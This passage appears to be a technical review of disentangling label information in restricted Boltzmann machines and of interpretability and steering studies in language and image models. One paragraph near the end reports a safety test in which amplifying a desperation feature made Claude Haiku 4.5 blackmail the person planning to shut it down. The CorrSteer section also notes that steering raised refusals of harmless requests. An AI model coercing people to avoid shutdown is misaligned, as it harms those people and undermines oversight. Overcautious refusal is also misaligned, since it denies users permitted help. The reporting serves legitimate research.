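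Four digits give three independent class-difference vectors, and the researchers partly released three units from the constraint. Each of these units may align with the vector of a single digit (1, 2 or 3) but must stay perpendicular to the other two vectors. Switching on one of them produces its digit, and switching off all three produces 0s. The constrained units respond only weakly to which digit is present and capture short pieces of stroke and local contrast.

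For the photographs, the researchers trained one machine with eyeglasses as the label and another with smiling. In both, flipping the released unit during sampling moves the generated faces toward the other class, and shortly after the flip most other facial features are still the same. The researchers judged this by looking at samples and did not measure how much other attributes changed. Some change is likely, because the q for smiling probably also includes raised cheekbones. The same problem arises in concept erasure, where He and colleagues discuss SPLINCE, a method that removes a representation's covariance with one label while preserving its covariance with another.

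In the protein machine, the released unit has negative weights on the gap symbol around positions 35 to 40, which bacterial sequences often lack. It does not respond to features that both groups share, such as the pair of glycines. The researchers generated 10,000 sequences with the unit in each state and compared their amino acid frequencies with those of real sequences. The frequencies matched closely, both in the gaps and elsewhere. Sequences generated with the unit at 0 usually have the bacterial lysine at position 19 and a characteristic triplet of amino acids at positions 8 to 10, while those generated with the unit at 1 have the glycine at position 49 that eukaryotes conserve.

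The researchers also started from real sequences, flipped the released unit after 512 of 1,024 sampling steps, and tracked the class with a linear classifier. The predicted class changed more quickly than the sequences' likelihood settled, which suggests that a sequence can change class before it loses its other features. But a linear classifier relies largely on the same average differences that make up q, so the test shows that the released unit shifts these differences, not that a biologist would accept the result as a natural protein of the other group.

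### A test on model proteins

*Manipulating specificity in biological sequences with representation learning* (Boccato, 2025) tested the method on lattice proteins, for which sequence quality can be computed exactly. A lattice protein is a chain of 27 amino acids that folds onto a 3 × 3 × 3 grid, and a formula gives the probability that a sequence folds into a chosen structure. The sequences that fold into the structure used in this study form two clusters with opposite electric charges at six positions.

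Boccato trained an RBM with 150 hidden units, one of them released. Flipping that unit changed 12.8 of the 27 positions on average. The six charged positions nearly always changed, and so did about seven of the other 21. Two sequences from different clusters differ at far more positions, 24.6 on average. The generated sequences had an average folding probability of 0.995. As a baseline, Boccato flipped a randomly chosen unit in an ordinary RBM, and the changes at the six charged positions did not stand out from those elsewhere. Flipping the unit most correlated with the label would have been a harder comparison.

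A second experiment used the WW domain, with its sequences divided into three classes and a released unit that had three possible states instead of two. After training, none of the states corresponded to the rarest class. Training makes the released unit match the label only if that raises the likelihood, and a rare class contributes little to the likelihood. When Boccato repeated some of the sequences to balance the classes, each class had its own state. But when Boccato moved one sequence from the most common class into the rarest, an RBM from an earlier study assigned most of the resulting samples to the remaining class.

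*From Scarce Functional Labels to Label-Aware Generation in Homologous Protein Families* takes a different route to control. That study also describes an RBM with an extra label variable ℓ, connected to every hidden unit, which adds the terms

−φ(ℓ) − Σμ Lμ(ℓ)hμ

to the energy. Here φ is a bias for each label and Lμ(ℓ) is the push that label ℓ exerts on hidden unit μ. Fixing the label pushes all the hidden units toward a pattern typical of that class, so the representation can stay spread out. The machine needs labels during training, but it can also learn from unlabelled sequences if one sets these two terms to zero for them.

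### Constraining every unit

If no unit is released, the whole machine is insensitive to the direction q. For the Ising model, such a machine generates grids without magnetization even at temperatures where real grids are strongly magnetized. Its heat capacity, which measures how much the energy fluctuates, and its susceptibility both still peak near the critical temperature. The machine still models much of how neighbouring spins vary together, even without their overall direction.

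The fully constrained machine produces blurred mixtures of 0s and 1s when trained on digits, and recognizable but ambiguous faces when trained on faces. When the label is eyeglasses, the eyes look closed or darkened, and when it is smiling, the mouth is slightly open without a full smile. The protein sequences remain plausible. The researchers predicted their structures with AlphaFold and scored their similarity to natural structures from 0 to 1, where values above 0.5 indicate a similar fold. Sequences from both the ordinary and the fully constrained machine scored above 0.7.

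Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues attribute the difference to how far apart the classes are. No real digit lies halfway between a 0 and a 1, and strongly magnetized grids are either up or down. Faces and proteins vary more continuously, so an example with an ambiguous label can still resemble the data.

A further experiment used only 0s, half of them white on black and half black on white, with the background colour as the label. The fully constrained machine generated noisy backgrounds in which the 0 was still recognizable, because neighbouring pixels along the stroke tended to share a colour. Averaging the images could not have revealed the shape, because each image and its negative cancel out.

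### Information left after the constraints

Inputs with zero correlation can still carry information about the label, and we can calculate how much for the four-pixel data. Suppose three units have weights (1, −1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 1, 1), which are all perpendicular to q and together cover every direction the constraint allows. If their inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the picture must be (1, 0, 0, 0), which has label 1 with probability 16/17. The three inputs identify every picture except A = (1, 1, 0, 0) and B = (0, 0, 1, 1), which both give 0, 0 and 2. Being unable to distinguish A from B loses 0.40 of the 0.69 bits that a picture carries about its label, leaving 0.29 bits. A linear classifier does no better than chance with these inputs, but a nonlinear one can use the remaining information.

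Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues found the same with real digits. After they constrained all units, the linear classifier failed, but sufficiently complex classifiers recovered the digit from the inputs with maximum accuracy. The lower bound on mutual information came close to 1 bit. Boccato obtained a similar result from the constrained units of the lattice-protein machine. A linear classifier was right 55 percent of the time, about the share of the larger class, while a network with 16 hidden units made no errors.

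To remove more information, the researchers added quadratic constraints, which require the average product of any two hidden-unit inputs to be the same in both classes. Together with the linear constraints, they give the classes equal means and equal covariances in the space of inputs. A machine with 400 hidden units has 80,200 quadratic constraints, including those for squared inputs. The researchers enforced them by subtracting a large penalty on violations from the training objective instead of using a projection. Penalty weights of 10, 100 and 1,000 gave similar results.

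Sampling noise limits how precisely one can estimate the difference between the covariances. When the researchers compared the eigenvalues of the digit data with those expected from independent variables, only about 60 of 784 exceeded the noise threshold. The penalty automatically puts most weight on the largest components.

Under quadratic constraints, simple classifiers could not recover the digit, and complex ones achieved only moderate accuracy. The lower bound on mutual information levelled off well below 1 bit, though better classifiers might have raised it. The generated digits were also worse than with linear constraints alone.

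In the four-pixel example, quadratic constraints would remove nothing further. Within each class the pixels are independent and all have a variance of 0.16, so once the means are equal, the covariances of the inputs are equal too. The remaining 0.29 bits come from products of three or more inputs.

The Ising model required a modified quadratic constraint. Reversing all spins swaps the label but leaves the product of any two spins unchanged, so the original condition holds for any weights. The researchers imagined a weak external field that favours one direction and used the resulting small difference between the classes. A machine under this constraint generates unmagnetized grids, and the peaks in heat capacity and susceptibility disappear. But when the interactions are strong, classifiers can predict the sign of the magnetization from the inputs to its hidden units better than chance.

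Boccato found that quadratic constraints reduced sample quality. With one released unit, the constraints lowered the average folding probability of generated lattice proteins from 0.995 to 0.91, although they applied to only the two most important components of the covariance difference. Flipping the released unit also caused more changes outside the six charged positions. Exempting more units from the constraints raised the median folding probability again.

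In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out that some methods compute nonlinear features of a representation and then erase the concept linearly from those features. This prevents linear classifiers from recovering the concept from the same features, but nonlinear classifiers may still recover it. Their method minimizes a measure of dependence that, with suitable settings, is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent. It works in many small steps, so they can track how much useful information is lost during erasure. They find that erasure does less damage in more capable language models, whose representations they describe as better disentangled.

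### The cost in likelihood

Constraints limit how well an RBM can fit its data. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues measured the loss of fit as the drop in test-data log-likelihood compared with an ordinary RBM. In the table, "erasure" means constraining all units and "disentangling" means constraining all but one. The losses are per pixel for the digits, per spin for the Ising model and per position for the proteins. The percentages are relative to the ordinary RBM's log-likelihood.

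| Data | Loss from erasure | Loss from disentangling |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1 | 0.016 (30%) | 0.005 (10%) |
| Ising model, β = 0.44 | 0.18 (40%) | about 0 (about 0%) |
| KH domain | 0.09 (6%) | 0.04 (3%) |

The losses are small per pixel but add up over an image. For the digits, disentangling lowers the log-likelihood by 784 × 0.005 ≈ 3.9 per image, which makes a typical test image about 50 times less probable under the model. Erasure lowers it by about 12.5, which makes the image about 280,000 times less probable. For the proteins, the corresponding factors are about 12 and 270.

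Erasing the label degrades the model more when the label carries more information about the data. In the Ising model, erasure has little effect when interactions are weak, because the spins are then almost random and the sign of the magnetization carries little information about them. The effect grows as the interactions become stronger and the grid magnetizes.

These numbers are estimates, because the constant Z in the RBM's probability takes too much computation to calculate exactly. The researchers estimated it by going through a series of intermediate models between the RBM and a simple model with independent units. Going in one direction tends to overestimate the likelihood and going in the other to underestimate it, so the true value should lie between the two. The researchers left out the faces to save computation. In *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Béreux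 and Decelle (2024) report that estimates made along the path of training can be more accurate than traditional estimates like these. They also note that slow sampling makes training less accurate when the data form separate clusters, as 0s and 1s do.

To explain the costs, the researchers analysed a simplified machine in which every unit has a normal distribution except one ±1 unit that represents the class. The other hidden units then model the variation within the classes. After suitable scaling, their best weights are eigenvectors of the within-class covariance matrix, the directions along which the data vary independently. The eigenvalue λ measures the variance along such a direction, and modelling a direction with λ above 1 adds

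½(λ − 1 − log λ)

to the log-likelihood.

Making the weights perpendicular to q removes one direction from this matrix. By a result known as the Poincaré separation theorem, the new eigenvalues λ′ interlace with the old ones:

λ₁ ≥ λ₁′ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₂′ ≥ …

The constraint cannot raise any eigenvalue or lower it below the next one in the original list. How far the eigenvalues fall depends on the angle between q and the eigenvectors. If q points along an eigenvector with λ = 5, and the machine has enough units to model all the eigenvalues above 1, the constraint lowers the average log-likelihood by ½(5 − 1 − log 5) ≈ 1.2. If q points along an eigenvector with λ = 1, the log-likelihood doesn't change. Disentangling therefore reduces the likelihood only slightly when the classes differ in a direction along which the members of each class vary little.

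Constraining the ±1 unit as well prevents the machine from representing two separate classes, which explains why erasure causes a larger loss. The relative losses from this simplified calculation match the estimates for the real machines fairly well.

### Controlling the label with few labelled examples

The method needs labels only to compute q, so a rough estimate of q may be enough. The theory section gave a formula for the cosine of the angle between the q computed from a small labelled subset and the full q. The number of labelled examples in that formula is per class, as in the derivation in the RBM paper's supplement, although the paper's main text describes it as the total.

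At the lowest cosine for the digits, about 0.6, the constraint still misses much of the true q. The component perpendicular to the estimate has 80 percent of q's length, and the constrained units can use it. Their correlations with the label are then zero on the labelled subset but not necessarily on the full data.

The released unit nevertheless worked in practice. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues trained two RBMs, each with q estimated from a small labelled set. In both, the state of the released unit corresponded to the generated digit, though the digits were noisier with the smaller set. For comparison, they trained ordinary RBMs on only the labelled 0s or only the labelled 1s. These overfitted, giving much higher likelihoods to their training images than to new ones. The constrained machine, which also learned from the unlabelled images, showed no such gap. This matters for data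 such as the KH proteins, where the researchers could collect reliable labels for only about 10 percent of the sequences.

### Control as a product of training

The released unit controls the label in a machine whose training prevented the other units from doing so, which does not show that the ordinary machine contained such a unit. The study directly tests an ordinary machine only in the clamping experiment on the Ising model, where the most correlated unit failed to control the label.

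Two machines can generate exactly the same data and still differ in whether a few hidden units control the class. Roussel and colleagues show this for the Hopfield model, a model of a magnet that stores several patterns of spins. An RBM can represent this model with one real-valued hidden unit per pattern. Each pattern strongly activates its own unit, and updating the hidden units in pairs is enough to move the machine from one pattern to another. Rotating the weights, so that every hidden unit becomes a mixture of the original ones, doesn't change the probability of any spin configuration. But each pattern now activates all the hidden units, and changing one or two of them no longer switches the pattern.

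Ordinary training on data from the Hopfield model generally led to the mixed arrangement. When Roussel and colleagues added a penalty for pairs of units that are strongly active together, training produced one unit per pattern, without using any labels. Machines with 0/1 or ±1 hidden units do not have this exact freedom to rotate. But disentangling barely worsened the fit for the Ising model, which indicates that these machines can also fit the data about equally well with or without a controlling unit.

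Researchers have since used training to decide where other kinds of networks store a capability. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets the user specify which parameters each training example may update. A chosen part of the network then learns a particular capability, and deleting that part removes it. As with the released unit, the capability's location results from the training method and isn't evidence of where an ordinarily trained network would store it.

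## Intervention in language and image networks: do label-correlated units matter?

When Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues clamped the unit that correlated best with the label in a small Ising RBM, the generated grids kept their class. Researchers have run similar tests on much larger language and image networks, with mixed results. Some of these networks, like the RBMs, never received the label during training. Others learned to predict it, so their units should correlate with it, but the network may not depend on the units that correlate most.

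### The sentiment unit

The best-known favourable case is in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model reads a review one byte (roughly one character) at a time and predicts the next byte. Its 4,096 units carry their values forward from byte to byte, so together they summarize the text so far. Training took a month and used no sentiment labels.

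The researchers then ran labelled reviews through the model, recorded the units' final values and trained a linear classifier on them. They penalized the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to zero. Among the units with nonzero weights, one stood out. On film reviews from the website IMDB, the distribution of its values has two peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones. A threshold on this unit alone classifies 92.30 percent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier using all 4,096 units. If the values were normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, the class means would be about 2.85 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.82.

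Radford and colleagues report no untrained network for comparison, but they cite a classifier that other researchers trained directly on labelled reviews, using sequences of up to three words. That classifier reached 91.87 percent, which a single unit with random weights would be very unlikely to match.

Radford and colleagues tested whether the unit influences the output by fixing its value at 1 or −1 at every step while the model generated new reviews. The reviews were positive with the unit at 1 and mostly negative with it at −1. Some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences, and one opened with "Great little item." They suggest that this reflects the training data, which has over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. Their evidence is a page of random samples. They didn't measure how often the intervention worked or try fixing other units.

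The test was also easier than the one on the Ising machine, where the other hidden units kept an already magnetized grid in its state. The unit in the language model was fixed from the start of each review, so there was no earlier text of the opposite sentiment to overcome. Fixing the unit halfway through a positive review would be a closer comparison.

It remains unclear why sentiment ended up in one unit. Knowing whether a review is positive helps to predict its words, but that doesn't explain why the information isn't spread across many units. Radford and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the network's design, which updates each unit by multiplying its value by numbers specific to that unit. This may favour representations in which single units stand for single properties. Roussel and colleagues' RBM for the Hopfield model doesn't favour such representations.

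They also infer from the small gap between 92.30 and 92.88 percent that this one unit holds almost all the sentiment information the model retains. The gap doesn't establish this, because other units could hold copies of the same information. Removing the unit and measuring the model's performance would be a better check. Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest did this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), and *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes the effect on performance as equivocal. This is consistent with the generation test, because if other units carry similar information, forcing one unit to an extreme value can still change the text even though removing it makes little difference.

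### Removing class-selective units from image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, asked whether the units that respond most selectively to one class are also the ones an image classifier depends on. They tested three networks, all trained on the class labels: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer one for the much larger ImageNet collection. They measured selectivity with an index borrowed from neuroscience,

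selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is a unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all other classes. A unit with an average activity of 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has an index of 0.5. Like ρ, the index compares class means. Unlike ρ, it ignores how much the activity varies within a class, so a noisy unit and a reliable one can have the same index.

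The researchers set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose. They then compared the ranking of units by selectivity with the ranking by this damage. For the digits the rank correlation was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted damage. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers and was absent in the later ones. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others. Mutual information between a unit's activity and the class predicted damage no better than selectivity did.

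One possible explanation is redundancy. Suppose five identical units each add 1 to the score for "cat", and the next-best class scores 3. Removing any one of the five leaves "cat" ahead by 4 to 3, so each unit looks unimportant, but removing three changes the answer. Leavitt and Morcos cite evidence of this kind from a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues. The study confirmed the result for single units, but removing many units in succession suggested that selectivity is useful.

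The overall loss can also hide serious damage to individual classes. According to Leavitt and Morcos, a 2018 follow-up by Zhou and colleagues found that removing a class-selective unit lowers accuracy for particular classes, though not always for the class the unit prefers. Accuracy for other classes often rises enough to offset the drop, so the average barely changes.

### Training against selectivity

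Removing a unit from a finished network shows how well the rest of the network copes without it. It doesn't show whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training objective of image classifiers to

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity.

A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Training here used the labels twice, in the classification task and in the selectivity term.

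Their main network, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6 percent after ordinary training. An index of 0.35 means that a unit is about twice as active for its preferred class as for the others. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6 percent. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, where a unit is only about 1.3 times as active for its preferred class, accuracy was no worse than after ordinary training. Stronger penalties eventually lowered accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, down to about 25 percent at α = 5. A second network, trained on CIFAR-10, lost only about 2 points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20.

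The penalty applies only to single units, so the selectivity might have shifted into combinations of units, like the rotated clouds in the background section. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the most selective weighted sum of its units. The selectivity of this sum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Some class information must remain in those layers, because the output layer computes its class scores from weighted sums of the units below it.

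These networks can thus classify well with far less selective units, but a normally trained network may still use its selective units. The same caution applied to the RBM with a released unit.

### Encoded and used information in a language model

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied a case closer to the RBMs. Their main model was M-BERT, which learned to predict missing words in text from many languages and received no grammatical labels. Each of its layers represents a word by the values of 768 neurons. The researchers ranked these neurons by their relevance to attributes such as tense, number and gender, in 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. They compared three rankings:

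- "Linear" trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and orders the neurons by the size of their weights.
- "Gaussian" assumes that the neurons' values are normally distributed and adds neurons one at a time, always choosing the one that most improves classification.
- "Probeless" orders the neurons by the difference between their class averages and needs no classifier.

For an attribute with two values, Probeless is close to ranking neurons by correlation. It scores each neuron by the difference between its mean activations for the two values, and these differences are the neurons' counterpart of the class-difference vector. But it doesn't divide by the neuron's standard deviation, so it favours neurons whose activations vary widely.

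Researchers had usually judged such a ranking by training a classifier on the top-ranked neurons and measuring its accuracy, which depends on the quality of both the ranking and the classifier. Antverg and Belinkov separated the two by combining each ranking with classifiers that hadn't produced it, and by adding random and reversed rankings. In about half of all cases, one classifier did better with randomly chosen neurons, or even with those ranked least relevant, than the other did with its own top-ranked neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier had this advantage and sometimes the linear one did. The Gaussian classifier also did relatively well on Hewitt and Liang's control task, which suggests that part of its accuracy came from memorizing words.

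To find out which neurons the model uses, the researchers changed the values of the top-ranked neurons in one layer and let the remaining layers predict the word. They counted a change as successful if the model now predicted a different form of the same word. When the attribute was tense, for example, "makes" should become "made" rather than "prepared". They did this for English, French and Spanish.

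Setting neurons to zero achieved almost nothing. In layer 2, about 400 of the 768 neurons could usually be set to zero without affecting the predictions. Moving the neurons towards the average of the other class worked much better. If q and q′ are the average values for the current and the desired class, the new value of a neuron is

h + a(q′ − q),

where a is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and decreases to 0 for the lowest-ranked one. For Spanish gender, moving the 50 neurons that Probeless ranked highest in layer 2 changed 37 percent of the predictions in the intended way and made 49 percent wrong overall. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero made 1 percent wrong, and none in the intended way.

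The next table gives the share of successful changes in layer 2 once adding more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

The Gaussian ranking was the best at finding small sets of neurons for classification, but here it comes last for every attribute. Probeless was usually the weakest of the three for classification but does well here. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not identical to it.

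Probeless's advantage may come partly from the test itself. The intervention moves each neuron by a multiple of the difference between the class averages, and Probeless selects the neurons for which this difference is largest, so it changes the layer more with the same number of neurons. Comparing the rankings at equal sizes of change would be fairer. A factor of 8 also probably pushes the top neurons well outside their normal range, so the test shows which neurons can change the output when moved that far.

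### Selecting features by correlation and testing them by steering

In recent work on language models, researchers often examine the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the neurons themselves. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, use the Pearson correlation to find features that improve a model's answers. The label is whether the model's answer was right. It doesn't exist until the model has answered, so it cannot have entered the model's training. (On one benchmark the label is whether the model refused a harmful request. Developers often train chat models to do that, so there the separation is less clean.)

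The method works as follows:

1. Have the model answer a set of questions, and record how active each feature is while it writes its answers.
2. Correlate each feature's activity with the correctness of the answers, and select the feature with the highest positive correlation in each layer.
3. Calculate the average activity of each selected feature over the correct answers.
4. Steer the model by adding each feature's direction, multiplied by this average, to the model's internal activations as it writes.
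5. Keep only the features that improve the results on validation questions.

One version of the method stops after step 4, and another uses only the most correlated feature from the whole model. The table shows scores in percent for Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google.

| Benchmark | Unsteered | One feature | One per layer | One per layer, after step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 52.2 | 53.0 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
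| BBQ, ambiguous questions (social bias) | 59.5 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 46.6 | 46.6 | 73.8 | 66.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.4 | 53.6 | 40.3 | 53.1 |

On GSM8K, the results with one feature per layer had a standard deviation of 24 points across runs. Cho and colleagues attribute this variation to different steps of a calculation needing different steering.

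The number of features that survive step 5 indicates how far one can trust the correlations. In a larger model, LLaMA-3.1 8B, 31 features were considered for each of five benchmarks. Of these, 27 survived on HarmBench, 24 on MMLU, 17 and 14 on the two parts of BBQ, and only 5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In total, 87 of 155 survived, although each was the feature most correlated with success in its layer. Correlation is therefore useful for finding candidates, but intervention is needed to choose among them. The autoencoders for Gemma-2 2B have over 400,000 features between them, far too many to steer with one by one, whereas the correlations for all of them can be computed in a single pass through the data.

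Negative correlations were an even worse guide. A negatively correlated feature is more active when the model is wrong, but subtracting the most negatively correlated feature in every layer lowered the score on the unambiguous BBQ questions from 75 to 12 percent, and on MMLU-Pro from 14 to under 1 percent.

As a control, Cho and colleagues repeated the procedure with shuffled correctness labels and with randomly chosen features. Both gave about 6 percent on MMLU, which they describe as near chance. But MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would give 25 percent, and the steered model probably often failed to give a valid answer. The control therefore shows that steering with arbitrary features badly degrades the output and that correlated features avoid this, but it does not isolate what the correlated features contribute.

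Part of the gain on MMLU may also come from better-formatted answers. In one run, steering raised the score from 52.2 to 56.3 percent, but the unsteered model scored 55.4 percent when forced to choose one of the four letters. However, removing all features related to punctuation, code and other formatting left 89 percent of the average gain. A feature described as medical or mathematical could still affect the format, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

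The refusal features seem to promote refusal in general. In a run where steering increased refusals of harmful requests from 46 to 60 percent, refusals of harmless requests rose from 2 to 22 percent. This could not be seen from the label, which covered only harmful requests. At twice the normal strength, the model's behaviour broke down and it refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests.

### Correctness spread over many features

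Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, found much less use for single features. They worked with multiple-choice questions and a finer label, residual correctness, which measures how far the model should have raised or lowered the probability it gave each option. If that probability is p, the label is 1 − p for a correct option and −p for a wrong one. A correct option with a probability of 0.6 scores 0.4, and a wrong one with 0.3 scores −0.3.

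CORAL trains a small neural network to predict residual correctness from all the activations in one layer, rather than selecting features, and leaves the language model unchanged. It then adds these predictions to the answer probabilities the model has already computed. For DeepSeek-7B-Chat, this raised accuracy from 50.8 to 54.0 percent on MMLU and from 55.7 to 73.1 percent on RACE, a reading comprehension test. Miao and colleagues call this steering, but it doesn't change the activations. The gains show that the activations contain information about the right answer that the model's output doesn't fully reflect. In Antverg and Belinkov's terms, this is evidence that the information is encoded, but not that the model uses it.

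To test single features, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders and selected 300 features, partly by correlating their activity with the label, as CorrSteer does. They removed one feature at a time and measured the change in calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The mean change was about 0.01 percentage points. Redundancy could explain such a small change, as it could in the image classifiers, but steering with many features together didn't help either. Steering with the 128 features that had looked most beneficial in the removal test lowered accuracy by 0.12 points and raised calibration error by 0.14 points.

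Miao and colleagues also applied CorrSteer to the same DeepSeek model, and the model's accuracy on MMLU stayed at the unsteered level of about 51 percent. They conclude that correctness is a distributed signal that single features don't capture. Their results fit this view, but they would look much the same if the autoencoders had failed to find the right features. Cho and colleagues had used other models, with autoencoders that other groups had published. The disagreement at least shows that selecting features by correlation can work in one model and fail in another.

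### Why a correlation can mispredict an intervention

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example of a unit that correlates perfectly with a network's output but has no effect on it. Two units always have the same value, and the output depends only on the second. The first unit's correlation with the output is 1, and a regression predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1. But raising the first unit while leaving the second alone doesn't change the output. More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because the two units would never differ.

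Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary in the data, the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. This is common in practice, because ten prompts can differ from each other in at most nine independent directions, while a language model's activations have thousands. In the groups of prompts that Guo and colleagues used, nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside the directions that the data covered.

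A regression can also mislead within the range of the data. If the output is x³ and the data contain only x = −1 and x = 1, the line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. A small change in x therefore has about three times the effect that the line predicts.

These problems disappear for small interventions if one has access to the network's internals. A gradient, which takes one backward pass per prompt, gives the rate at which the output changes when a feature's direction is added to the activations. Guo and colleagues compared such gradients with regression slopes in GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1 8B on eleven kinds of task, including naming capitals, giving antonyms and simple arithmetic. The predicted quantity was the model's own log-probability for the answer, so neither the models' training nor the comparison used outside labels.

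For small amounts of steering, the median ratio of the measured effect to the gradient's prediction was between 1.000 and 1.001 in all four models. The regression slopes were too large, typically by a factor of 130 to 400 depending on the model. The researchers had selected these features because their slopes were large in separate data.

In a second test, Guo and colleagues removed single features and checked whether each method predicted the direction of the change correctly. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient gave the right sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases and the regression in only 17 to 35 percent. The regression scored below chance partly because of how they counted errors. It used a feature's activity only at the last position of the prompt, and many features were active only earlier. For those features it predicted no change, which they counted as a wrong sign. In three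 of the four models, the regression predicted a negligible effect for around a third of the selected features, although the gradient indicated a real one.

In one example, the larger Gemma model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical importance score ranked first barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations much less. The researchers chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. A fairer comparison is how often each method gave the top rank to the feature with the largest steering effect. In 28 comparisons across the four models, the gradient did so 16 times, the importance score 3 times and the regression slope once.

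The study compares prompts that have the same task, answer and length, in groups of at most eleven, so the correlations reflect small differences between similar prompts. A correlation with a label that divides the data into two very different classes, such as 0s and 1s, might better predict the effects of interventions. The gradient was also inaccurate when the researchers steered with five times a feature's highest observed activity, with most of the measured effects differing from its prediction by more than half. For strong steering, then, even a gradient is only useful for choosing candidates, which still need to be tested at the intended strength.

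### Predicting the effect from a feature's connections

A feature in a language model has separate incoming and outgoing connections, whereas a hidden unit in an RBM uses the same weights in both directions. The language model feature may therefore respond to a concept but affect something else.

A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a series of informal reports from the AI company's interpretability team, describes two features that both seem to represent green. Both are active when a language model is asked for the colour of grass. Similar passages activate them, and both directly promote words related to green. But suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

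Their effects differ because they influence different later features. The ineffective feature mostly connects to features for the numerical codes that programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. A feature that is active for two questions can therefore control the answer to only one of them.

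The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features by how likely they were to do this, and scored the position of the right feature from 0 (first) to 1 (last). Random ranking would average 0.5. When Claude was given only the passages that most activate each feature, the score was 0.457, barely better than random. Adding the words each feature directly promotes improved the score to 0.446, and then adding each feature's connections to later features improved it to 0.355.

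This is a modest improvement on a small test. The researchers had also chosen features that look alike, so descriptions of what activates them were bound to help little. Anthropic presents the results as preliminary.

The same note applies the method to a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has an opportunity to blackmail the person responsible. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, normally refuses to take part. Several of its features relate to desperation, but only one has connections that suggest acting on desperation rather than discussing it. When the researchers amplified these features, only that one made the model resort to blackmail.

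## Inspection of single units: does a unit have a meaning of its own?

A histogram of correlations counts hidden units one by one, which makes sense only if single units are the right things to count. They are not in one common kind of RBM, because replacing its hidden units with mixtures of those units may completely change the histogram without changing the model.

### Rotating Gaussian hidden units

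The hidden units in the four datasets have two states. A Gaussian hidden unit can instead take any real value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean I and variance 1. Without biases, the energy of a machine with such units is

E(v, h) = −Σμ Iμ(v)hμ + ½Σμ hμ².

Integrating e^(−E) over all hidden states gives the probability of a data point,

log P(v) = ½Σμ Iμ(v)² + constant = ½vᵀWWᵀv + constant,

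where each column of the matrix W holds the weights of one hidden unit. Rotating the hidden units means replacing W with WO, where OOᵀ is the identity matrix. Since WO(WO)ᵀ = WOOᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ, every data point keeps its probability.

Roussel and colleagues used this freedom to mix the patterns of the Hopfield model, which *On the equivalence of Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (2011) had shown to be equivalent to such a machine. The machine's weights therefore need not equal the patterns. *On the mapping between Hopfield networks and Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2021) replaces correlated patterns with orthogonal ones and notes that other factorizations of the network's interaction matrix would also work. According to the review *Restricted Boltzmann Machine, recent advances and mean-field theory* (2020), this explains why the weights of a trained machine do not match the patterns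 behind its data.

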